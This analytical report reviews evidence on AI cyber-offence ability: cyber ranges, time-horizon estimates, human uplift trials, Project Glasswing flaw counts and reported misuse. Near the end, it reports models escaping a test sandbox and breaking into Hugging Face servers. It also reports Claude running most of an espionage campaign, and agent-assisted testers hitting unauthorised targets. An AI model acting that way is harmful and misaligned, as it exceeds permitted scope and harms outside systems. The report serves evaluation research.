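AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. It drew no similar conclusion about industrial systems. The model failed "Cooling Tower" in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so it never reached the industrial equipment.

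The results on "The Last Ones" alone are weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better, because each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If nine completions fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence, since no model had completed it before. Small changes in the count are also common. For example, Digital Watch reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, while AISI's figure in May was 3.

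If the later checkpoint was stronger, as AISI believes, test results cited at release may understate what a later version of the model can do. A developer can keep training a model under the same name after sending a version to outside testers.

By the summer, completing "The Last Ones" was no longer unusual. In an update on 12 August, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. An early version of Claude Opus 5 completed the range in 8 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1.

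Success on "Cooling Tower" has been harder to repeat. In July, Mythos Preview was still the only model to have finished it, according to AISI's findings in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Mythos 5 failed to finish and completed fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview, although it had done better on Anthropic's exploit tests. Skill at writing exploits isn't enough to predict how well a model will do on a particular network.

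### Adding defences

On both of these ranges, nobody watches the network, no security software interferes, and setting off an alert has no consequences for the agent. The agent can therefore ignore the risk of detection, which forces a human attacker on a real network to work slowly and quietly.

AISI built a third range, "Doing Life", to close part of this gap. It resembles "The Last Ones" but has anti-virus software on every computer. The network also disables older, less secure protocols and requires computers to sign their traffic cryptographically so that an attacker can't alter messages on the way. As of July 2026, no model had completed it. In their best attempts, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had reached step 21 of 23, and Opus 5 had reached step 22.

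These basic defences stopped every model from reaching the goal, but the models still got into most of the network. The result is weak evidence of how models would do against a network with a security team, because "Doing Life" records suspicious activity but nothing happens in response.

The security company Irregular based its CyScenarioBench test on real cyber incidents. The simulated networks have monitoring that reacts to the attacker, and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are about security. The tasks range from single steps, such as adjusting attack code, through longer sequences to full campaigns in which the agent must choose between routes and recover from its mistakes. Irregular keeps the tasks private so that models can't be trained on them. Mythos 5 had an average success rate of 47.0% on the nine challenges that Anthropic runs.

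*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds a second AI agent to the network as a defender. While the attacker works, the defender monitors the machines, strengthens their settings and responds to intrusions. Without a defender, the attacker succeeded in 41% to 100% of attempts, depending on the scenario. The scenarios included professional and military-grade exercises with more than 20 computers. A more capable defender can lower those rates further. Because both sides improve as better models become available, such a test measures the balance between attack and defence at a given time, and can't easily show whether this year's attacker is stronger than last year's.

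Irregular's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suggest that defences matter even for a much stronger model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Tests on a range without defenders would have shown the improvement in network attacks, but not that evasion had barely changed. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra did break out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's expert-led tests.

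### How testers estimate a time horizon

Completions out of ten are hard to turn into a trend. To measure one, AISI uses the narrow suite to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR, a research non-profit, uses the same approach for software engineering. The calculation has three steps.

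Testers assign every task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task is 12 hours.

Next, the model attempts each task several times, and the testers fit a curve to its success rate against task length. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

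success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. The fit determines h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b, which sets how steeply the curve falls.

Finally, the testers read off the length at which the curve crosses the success rate they have chosen. Take an invented model for which the best fit has h = 60 minutes and b = 1:

| Human expert time | Success rate on the curve |
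|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 12 hours | 8% |

For a success rate of 80%, 1 + t ÷ 60 equals 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which gives t = 15 minutes. The same model has a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% and one hour at 50%, so a horizon means very little unless its success rate is also given.

AISI uses an 80% success rate in its main results. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. The 16 minutes describe the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may take much less or much more time.

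The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for a model. AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard. A model can therefore fail on tasks well below its horizon and succeed on some far above it.

### From horizons to doubling times

AISI calculates a horizon for each of the leading models, plots it against the date and fits an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every d months, then

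growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9 times a year. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in late 2024.

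A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

Few models determine the trend, so AISI tested the effect of leaving one out. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was excluded. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on one unusual model, but the check wouldn't detect an error that affects all of them, such as a mistaken human time for one of the long tasks.

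AISI also applied the calculation to METR's results and found that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's tasks and human times are different from AISI's, so the similar pace is a useful check. It is also relevant to the tension in claims like Anthropic's about Sonnet 5. Digital Watch reports that AISI thinks cyber skill may be emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If it is, the cyber and software horizons should rise together, as they have. But two similar trends can't prove a common cause, and they don't show what happens when a developer deliberately holds one skill back.

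### Independent estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made its own estimate in 2026 using METR's method, with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

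In an earlier estimate from June 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) combined five cyber benchmarks and found a doubling time of roughly 5 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Token budget per task | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 2.5 million | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long trend | Cyber | 50% | 2 million | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
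| Lyptus, recent trend | Cyber | 50% | 2 million | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | not stated | Up to June 2025 | about 5 months | about 5.3 times |
| METR's results, as AISI calculates them | Software | 80% | not stated | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The success rate is the most visible difference between AISI's and Lyptus's measurements, but it probably explains little of the gap between their doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months. If the curve keeps the same steepness from model to model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. AISI's November 2025 estimates fit this, with a doubling time of 8 months at both success rates. The horizon itself is shorter at a higher success rate. On a curve like the invented one above, Lyptus's three-hour horizon at 50% would be 45 minutes at 80%.

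The starting date matters more, since Lyptus's doubling time falls from 9.8 to 5.7 months when the trend starts in 2024 rather than 2019. AISI's trend starts even later, in late 2024, so it leaves out most of the slower period before reasoning models. The two teams also used different tasks and human experts. With methods this different, a one-month gap in doubling time is small, and both studies find that the pace since 2024 has been much faster than the long-run average.

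The studies agree less well on the horizons themselves. Peters found that the best models of June 2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Lyptus's figure of about three hours for models released in February 2026 is some 30 times longer. That would take five doublings in eight months, far faster than either study found. Much of the difference must come from the methods, and Peters acknowledges as weaknesses that each model had only one attempt at a task and that many of the human times were rough. A horizon from one study therefore can't be placed on another's trend line, though their growth rates can be compared with some care.

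Horizons also depend on the token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it 10 million tokens for the tasks it had failed.

### Models that exceed the suite

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's trend, but it is impossible to say by how much. To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails, and the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. With so few failures, the data don't show at what task length the success rate begins to fall, and a horizon of 50 hours might fit nearly as well as one of 500.

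AISI shows this uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 1,000 times and recalculating the horizon each time. For the two newest models, the upper end of the resulting range is very high. The ranges don't account for possible errors in the human task times, and AISI has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks. If an expert could do an "eight-hour" task in four hours, the estimated horizons of the strongest models would be too long.

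However, the limit of 2.5 million tokens makes the results understate what the models can do, as does AISI's simple harness, which gives a model less help than a determined attacker might. AISI accepts this because without the limit, success rates are so high that it could not calculate a horizon. The published figure for a strong model is therefore best used to compare that model with others tested under the same conditions.

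The ranges can't yet replace the narrow suite for calculating time horizons, and AISI doesn't use them that way because it has so few. "The Last Ones", at 20 hours, is longer than any task in the narrow suite, and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Taken alone, that result would put the model's 50% horizon above 20 hours and its 80% horizon below 20 hours. But it is only one task, its human completion time is an estimate, and its budget was 40 times larger than the narrow suite's.

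In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic has since published some evidence for a single jump, though it comes from tests of general ability, not cyber tests. Anthropic combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, on which it placed Mythos 5.1 in September. It found that scores jumped with Mythos Preview and that later models improved from that higher level at about the old pace. It is still unclear whether cyber skill has followed the same path. AISI is building harder ranges, some with active defences, to measure it.

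## Studies of people working with a model

Exploit tests and cyber ranges measure an agent working alone. An agent's score doesn't show how often people would have succeeded without the model, or how well they would use it.

Researchers can measure uplift directly with a trial. They assign some participants at random to work with the model and give everyone the same tasks and time limit. The control group has only search engines and ordinary security tools. Random assignment leaves only chance differences in skill between the groups, so a large gap in results probably comes from the model. Researchers can compare how many people succeed, how fast they work and how good the work is. They need to check quality because participants may report flaws that are trivial or don't exist.

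Very few trials on cyberattack tasks are public, and most of them are small.

### Trials of attack tasks

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study that Meta ran on its Llama 3 405B model. Sixty-two employees, half of them experts in attacking systems, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model and then an hour on a similar one with it. With the model, non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the model second, so practice may have improved the later results. The study is now mostly of historical interest, since Llama 3 is far behind current models.

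AISI commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 people below expert level, half of whom had access to AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of questions leading to a complete attack.

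Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The estimated gains in chain completion were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed.

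AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Safeguards and refusals also affected the result. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from the models as sold, which may be lower than uplift from the same models without refusals.

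### What a small trial can miss

An invented trial shows how an 18-point gain can fail to reach significance. Suppose 40 novices work with a model and 40 without. Eight people in the control group finish the task (20%), as do 15 in the model group (37.5%), so the measured uplift is 17.5 points. The standard error, which describes how much this figure would vary by chance if the researchers repeated the trial, is

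√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.375 × 0.625 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.099, or about 10 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from −2 to +37 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes an uplift large enough to almost triple the success rate.

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true uplift has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If 20% of the control group succeed, the smallest uplift that a trial can reliably detect is:

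| People in each group | Smallest uplift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 40 | 28 points |
| 80 | 20 points |
| 400 | 8 points |
| 1,100 | 5 points |

The RAND trial had about 78 people in each group before dividing them by skill. Under these assumptions, it would often have missed an uplift of 15 points across all participants, and even more often among novices alone. A developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a trial of this size has not shown that the uplift is small. Readers need the confidence interval to see how large an uplift the trial could not rule out.

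### A trial with a coding agent

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, found a much larger effect. They studied penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of this work, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through Claude Code, a tool that runs a model as an agent. The other person could not use any language model.

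Everyone had eight hours on an identical simulated network. Yu and colleagues checked each reported finding against evidence from the attempt, and security experts rated its severity from 1 to 8 points. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

| Result | People with the model | People without it | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
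| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Took actions outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model made no difference, chance would produce this result less than once in a thousand trials. The effect was large and consistent enough to detect with only 20 people per group. Still, the best score, 158, came from someone working without the model, and the group without it made 11 high-severity or critical findings that nobody with the model made.

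Unlike RAND's participants, the people in this trial had an agent that could carry out commands itself. They also faced fewer refusals, since Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because safety interruptions were rare. These two differences and the participants' experience could each help explain the larger uplift, so the two trials don't show how much newer models alone have changed the result.

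The trial also counted actions against targets that participants had no permission to attack, which a capability score leaves out. People with the model took 505 such actions, compared with 8 by people without it. Four participants accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was also common in the rest of the group. A security company would consider this a drawback of using the model, although an attacker would not care.

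### Whether novices or experts gain more

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how much a model helps novices and experts with reverse engineering. The 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, with a model available for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers measured each participant's rate of understanding by scoring their written explanations and dividing the score by the time taken. With a model, the novices' rate rose by 98% (p = 0.03), to about the level of the experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly, and the models' false statements sometimes misled them, especially about vulnerabilities. Participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o.

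RAND's results also suggest larger gains for novices, but a hacking contest gave the opposite result. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained most from agents, and less-skilled teams did worse with them. The organiser, Hack The Box, calls this a controlled comparison, but teams chose at registration whether to use agents. Those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their scores.

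How well people use a model may explain some of the disagreement. Tang, Janis and colleagues studied 41 participants who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour university contest (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). Poor prompts and missing context often held participants back more than the model's reasoning did. People with more expertise gave the assistant better technical detail, while some beginners repeated their request until they got an answer they liked. Other beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed and solved challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise. The study had no control group, so it can't measure uplift.

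A model can probably help a novice most when the task is fairly easy and the novice lacks standard knowledge. On a harder task, the user has to recognise which of the model's suggestions are wrong, and an expert can do that better. No public trial has yet tested this explanation by giving novices and experts a current agent on tasks of varying difficulty.

Models can also help defenders. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports two small experiments with 58 people in total. Participants working with a model raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer network intrusions.

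### Agents as a stand-in for people

Developers have practical reasons to test agents instead of people. Yu and colleagues paid their 40 participants a total of 40,000 yuan, before the cost of running the trial and grading the work. The best agent that Tang and colleagues tested would have come second in the university contest, at a cost of $96.32. Developers can also rerun an agent test on every new model, but they need new participants to repeat a human trial, because people who have already seen the tasks have an advantage.

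The stronger argument is that a capable agent may not need a skilled user. If an agent completes an attack after a simple request, anyone who can start the agent can get the same result. Testers can then estimate uplift by subtracting the success rate of people working without AI from the agent's success rate.

RAND's follow-up supports this argument. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only a little, to deal with unresponsive processes. One model saved time by building on another model's progress, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would be from a fresh start.

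Almost all of RAND's participants failed the harder challenges in the eight hours allowed, even those using 2025 chatbots. If the agents' success is repeatable, Claude Code raises the success rate on those tasks by almost 100 percentage points for a novice who can install it. By the time RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, its finding of little uplift was already out of date for agents that anyone could buy.

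Newer agents have also caught up with people on the reverse engineering tasks. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on the two programs from the earlier trial. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point (out of seven) of the best human participants on both programs. A developer could conclude without another human trial that a novice with one of these agents could get a good analysis of a small program.

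Testing an agent alone works less well as a substitute for studying people with a model when the agent can do only part of the task. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the agent did not reach the internal network in its single run alone. A tester who counted only that result would have concluded that the model offered no uplift. With human guidance, the same model was associated with a rise from 3 to 13 people out of 20 reaching the internal network. Participants often chose the next target or stopped the agent when its approach wasn't working. One run is weak evidence of what the agent could do alone, but the uplift for people doesn't depend on that run.

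An autonomous test can also overstate how useful a model is to most people. The same agent scored 76 by itself, while people using it averaged 66. Users may interrupt good work, ask for the wrong thing or fail to recognise a useful result. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that organisations testing the strongest models still needed considerable expertise to use them effectively. People may therefore achieve more or less with an agent than it achieves by itself.

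Liu and colleagues argue that capture-the-flag puzzles correspond to separate skills in an attack. An agent's results can therefore show where a model might help, but how much it would help remains a guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) makes this guess explicit with nine risk models that divide attacks into steps. Experts use a language model's test scores to estimate how much it would change the number of attackers, their success rate and the harm. Readers can see and dispute each assumption, but the estimates still come from judgement rather than from observing people using a model.

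### Why system cards rarely include trials

AI developers have run human trials in other fields. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several on biological and related weapons risks, including an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts. For cyber, the evidence in 2026 system cards comes almost entirely from agents working alone. This is true of the cyber scores Anthropic published for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Human experts led some of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, but those tests showed what the model could do and did not measure uplift against a control group.

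Anthropic's process allows it to skip costly trials for a model that does not advance its frontier. This saves money where the risk is probably lower, but it makes smaller models such as Sonnet 5 the least likely to get a trial. Their safety case then depends on the assumption that a model that is weaker on its own is also less useful to an attacker.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned a whole exercise.

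The interviewees also described problems that more money would not solve. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. Control participants can secretly use a chatbot. A developer may also change the model during the trial. One cybersecurity researcher noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. Even a well-run trial measures how people use AI now, while a release decision also depends on how well they will use it after months of practice.

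Comparing two models is even harder. If 30% of attackers would succeed with Sonnet 5 and 40% with Opus 4.8, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total.

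## Evidence from real software and real attacks

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. It gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similarly capable models. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

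The project shows what a model can do with software in current use, where nobody knows in advance which flaws exist. But it has no fixed budget and does not compare the model with another on the same work.

### Flaws found under Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, the top two grades of severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it would withhold most of the details until the patches were widely installed.

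Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outsiders can follow this part more easily, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found:

| Stage | Count on 2 November 2026 | Limits of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Outside firms have reviewed about 17% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious |
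| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | Includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 of these went out without an outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Patches take time, and Anthropic may miss some |

The firms judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be real. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because those reviewed were not a random sample. The patches are better evidence, because a maintainer with no stake in Anthropic's claims agreed that the code needed changing.

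Maintainers have patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic explained that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. This is plausible, especially for volunteers, but maintainers probably also consider some of the unpatched reports minor or mistaken.

Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it releases the details. Anyone can later compute the fingerprint of the released details and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records, so the fingerprints don't prove when it made a discovery.

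### The sceptics' case

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) rejected the view that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but his short post includes no comparison of models to support this. He also found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws Mythos found, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. That last objection was fair in June, and Anthropic has since answered it only in part.

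Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's published records. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers findings that both Claude and the software's maintainer had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% such a rating. Anthropic's own figures from May also suggest that Claude overrates severity. Of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and people had then checked, 62.4% kept such a rating. Any total that relies on Claude's ratings therefore needs to be reduced substantially.

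Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave a total of 421 patched flaws while its detailed list had 202. In 18 cases, the maintainer had released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. VulnCheck had earlier described one such case in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The security startup AISLE had found and fixed the flaw well before Anthropic reported it. These overlaps show that other people and tools can find some of the same flaws, but they don't show how many.

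Some early doubts have not lasted. In April, VulnCheck found only one entry in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws, that explicitly credited Glasswing. By November, Anthropic's disclosure programme had 230 CVE entries.

### Epoch AI's review

In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reaches different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

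To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of this trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The two intervals overlap, but Mythos Preview also beat GPT-5.5 directly on harder exploit tests such as ExploitGym. Epoch AI thinks some people saw no difference between the models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

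The index relies on prepared tests, so it can't show by itself that the jump carries over to other software. To support that claim, Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview often achieved arbitrary code execution by exploiting real flaws, which earlier models rarely did. There is good evidence that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, but the evidence for how much it improved in practice comes much more from Anthropic's own claims.

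Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, because models already scored close to the maximum on the existing ones. It counted the high and critical flaws published by 21 large organisations instead. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The difficulty is that

flaws found = money spent on searching × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. If the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on searching, they found no more flaws per dollar with the model than with earlier tools. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for Glasswing, so spending probably rose sharply, but nobody has published how much.

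AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is only moderate evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

The other case is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model found more than the earlier tools had. This is good evidence that the earlier tools had left little to find in curl, but it doesn't show that they would do as well on less scrutinized software.

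Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear. It thought the model had improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Garrity's later figures make the improvement in judging severity less certain, although a model can exaggerate severity and still judge it better than its predecessors did.

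The November counts don't settle the question either, because they include neither the cost of the scanning nor an older model's results on the same code. If Epoch AI is right, a developer's claim that a new model is weak at exploitation implies little about how well it finds flaws. Anthropic wrote in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws.

### Whether attackers have used the flaws

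In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws credited to AI with VulnCheck's records of real attacks. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws published in the first half of 2026. They had exploited one of the 126 published flaws attributed to Glasswing. Garrity concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence, though he did not dismiss it.

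The low rate is weak evidence of what models can do for attackers. Defenders found most of these flaws and had a chance to fix them, so the rate may be low because the defenders succeeded. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to publish it or credit the model.

Garrity's figures on how quickly flaws are attacked are more informative. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, similar to 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. There was no general surge in rapid attacks by June, but Mythos Preview was then available only to selected organisations, and evidence of exploitation often appears months later.

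### Misuse that developers have reported

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage operation that used its model Claude (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*). The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in its summary that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

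Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, later compared this group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but it used only 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, the same number as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated a medium risk. It stood out because it used an agent that linked the stages of the attack and made decisions along the way. This is a reason to take gains in general agentic ability seriously even when a model's exploit scores stay low.

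The published account of Claude's role comes from Anthropic, and a law firm's summary adds no evidence. Only Anthropic and the attackers could have seen the full record of what the model did. The figure of 80 to 90% of the operation is also hard to interpret, because it could mean a share of the commands, the hours or the decisions.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. The share that Anthropic rated a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The rating adds up scores for the threat the user poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm, so an account can score highly without any known victim. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, and its researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

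Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. For example, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One group with ties to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. Another group, which included two students at a Chinese university, targeted about 50. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown in a month.

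All the cyber cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are weaker than Mythos at cyber offence. Much of the work in these cases was gathering information, using stolen passwords and sorting through data, which the exploit tests don't measure. Anthropic argues that the risk is greater across a whole attack than in exploit development alone. A low exploit score for a Sonnet model therefore provides limited reassurance about its use in real attacks.

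Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable models and says safeguards make the models much less useful for harmful cyber tasks. Restricted access to Mythos may also explain the result, and the finding excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

Outside sources confirm only part of this record. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July on a method the Russian-linked group used for theft and malware delivery. The report is evidence that the attacks happened, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of what Claude did in them.

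Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled activity it could assess in the first half of 2026 still added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. This finding is closer to what the 832 accounts showed than to the September cases. It is still consistent with the September cases, because Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel.

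### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. The testers had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The break-ins were accidental, but they are evidence of what models can do against targets that no tester had prepared.

OpenAI's case involved the most advanced skills. In July, models working on ExploitGym escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models exploited previously unknown flaws and that such attacks are possible without the target's source code. Most exploit tests give agents that code. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model similar in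 scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

The case can't be compared directly with a benchmark score. It shows what many agents achieved by sharing discoveries over several days and using an unusually large amount of computing power, not what one agent could do in a single attempt.

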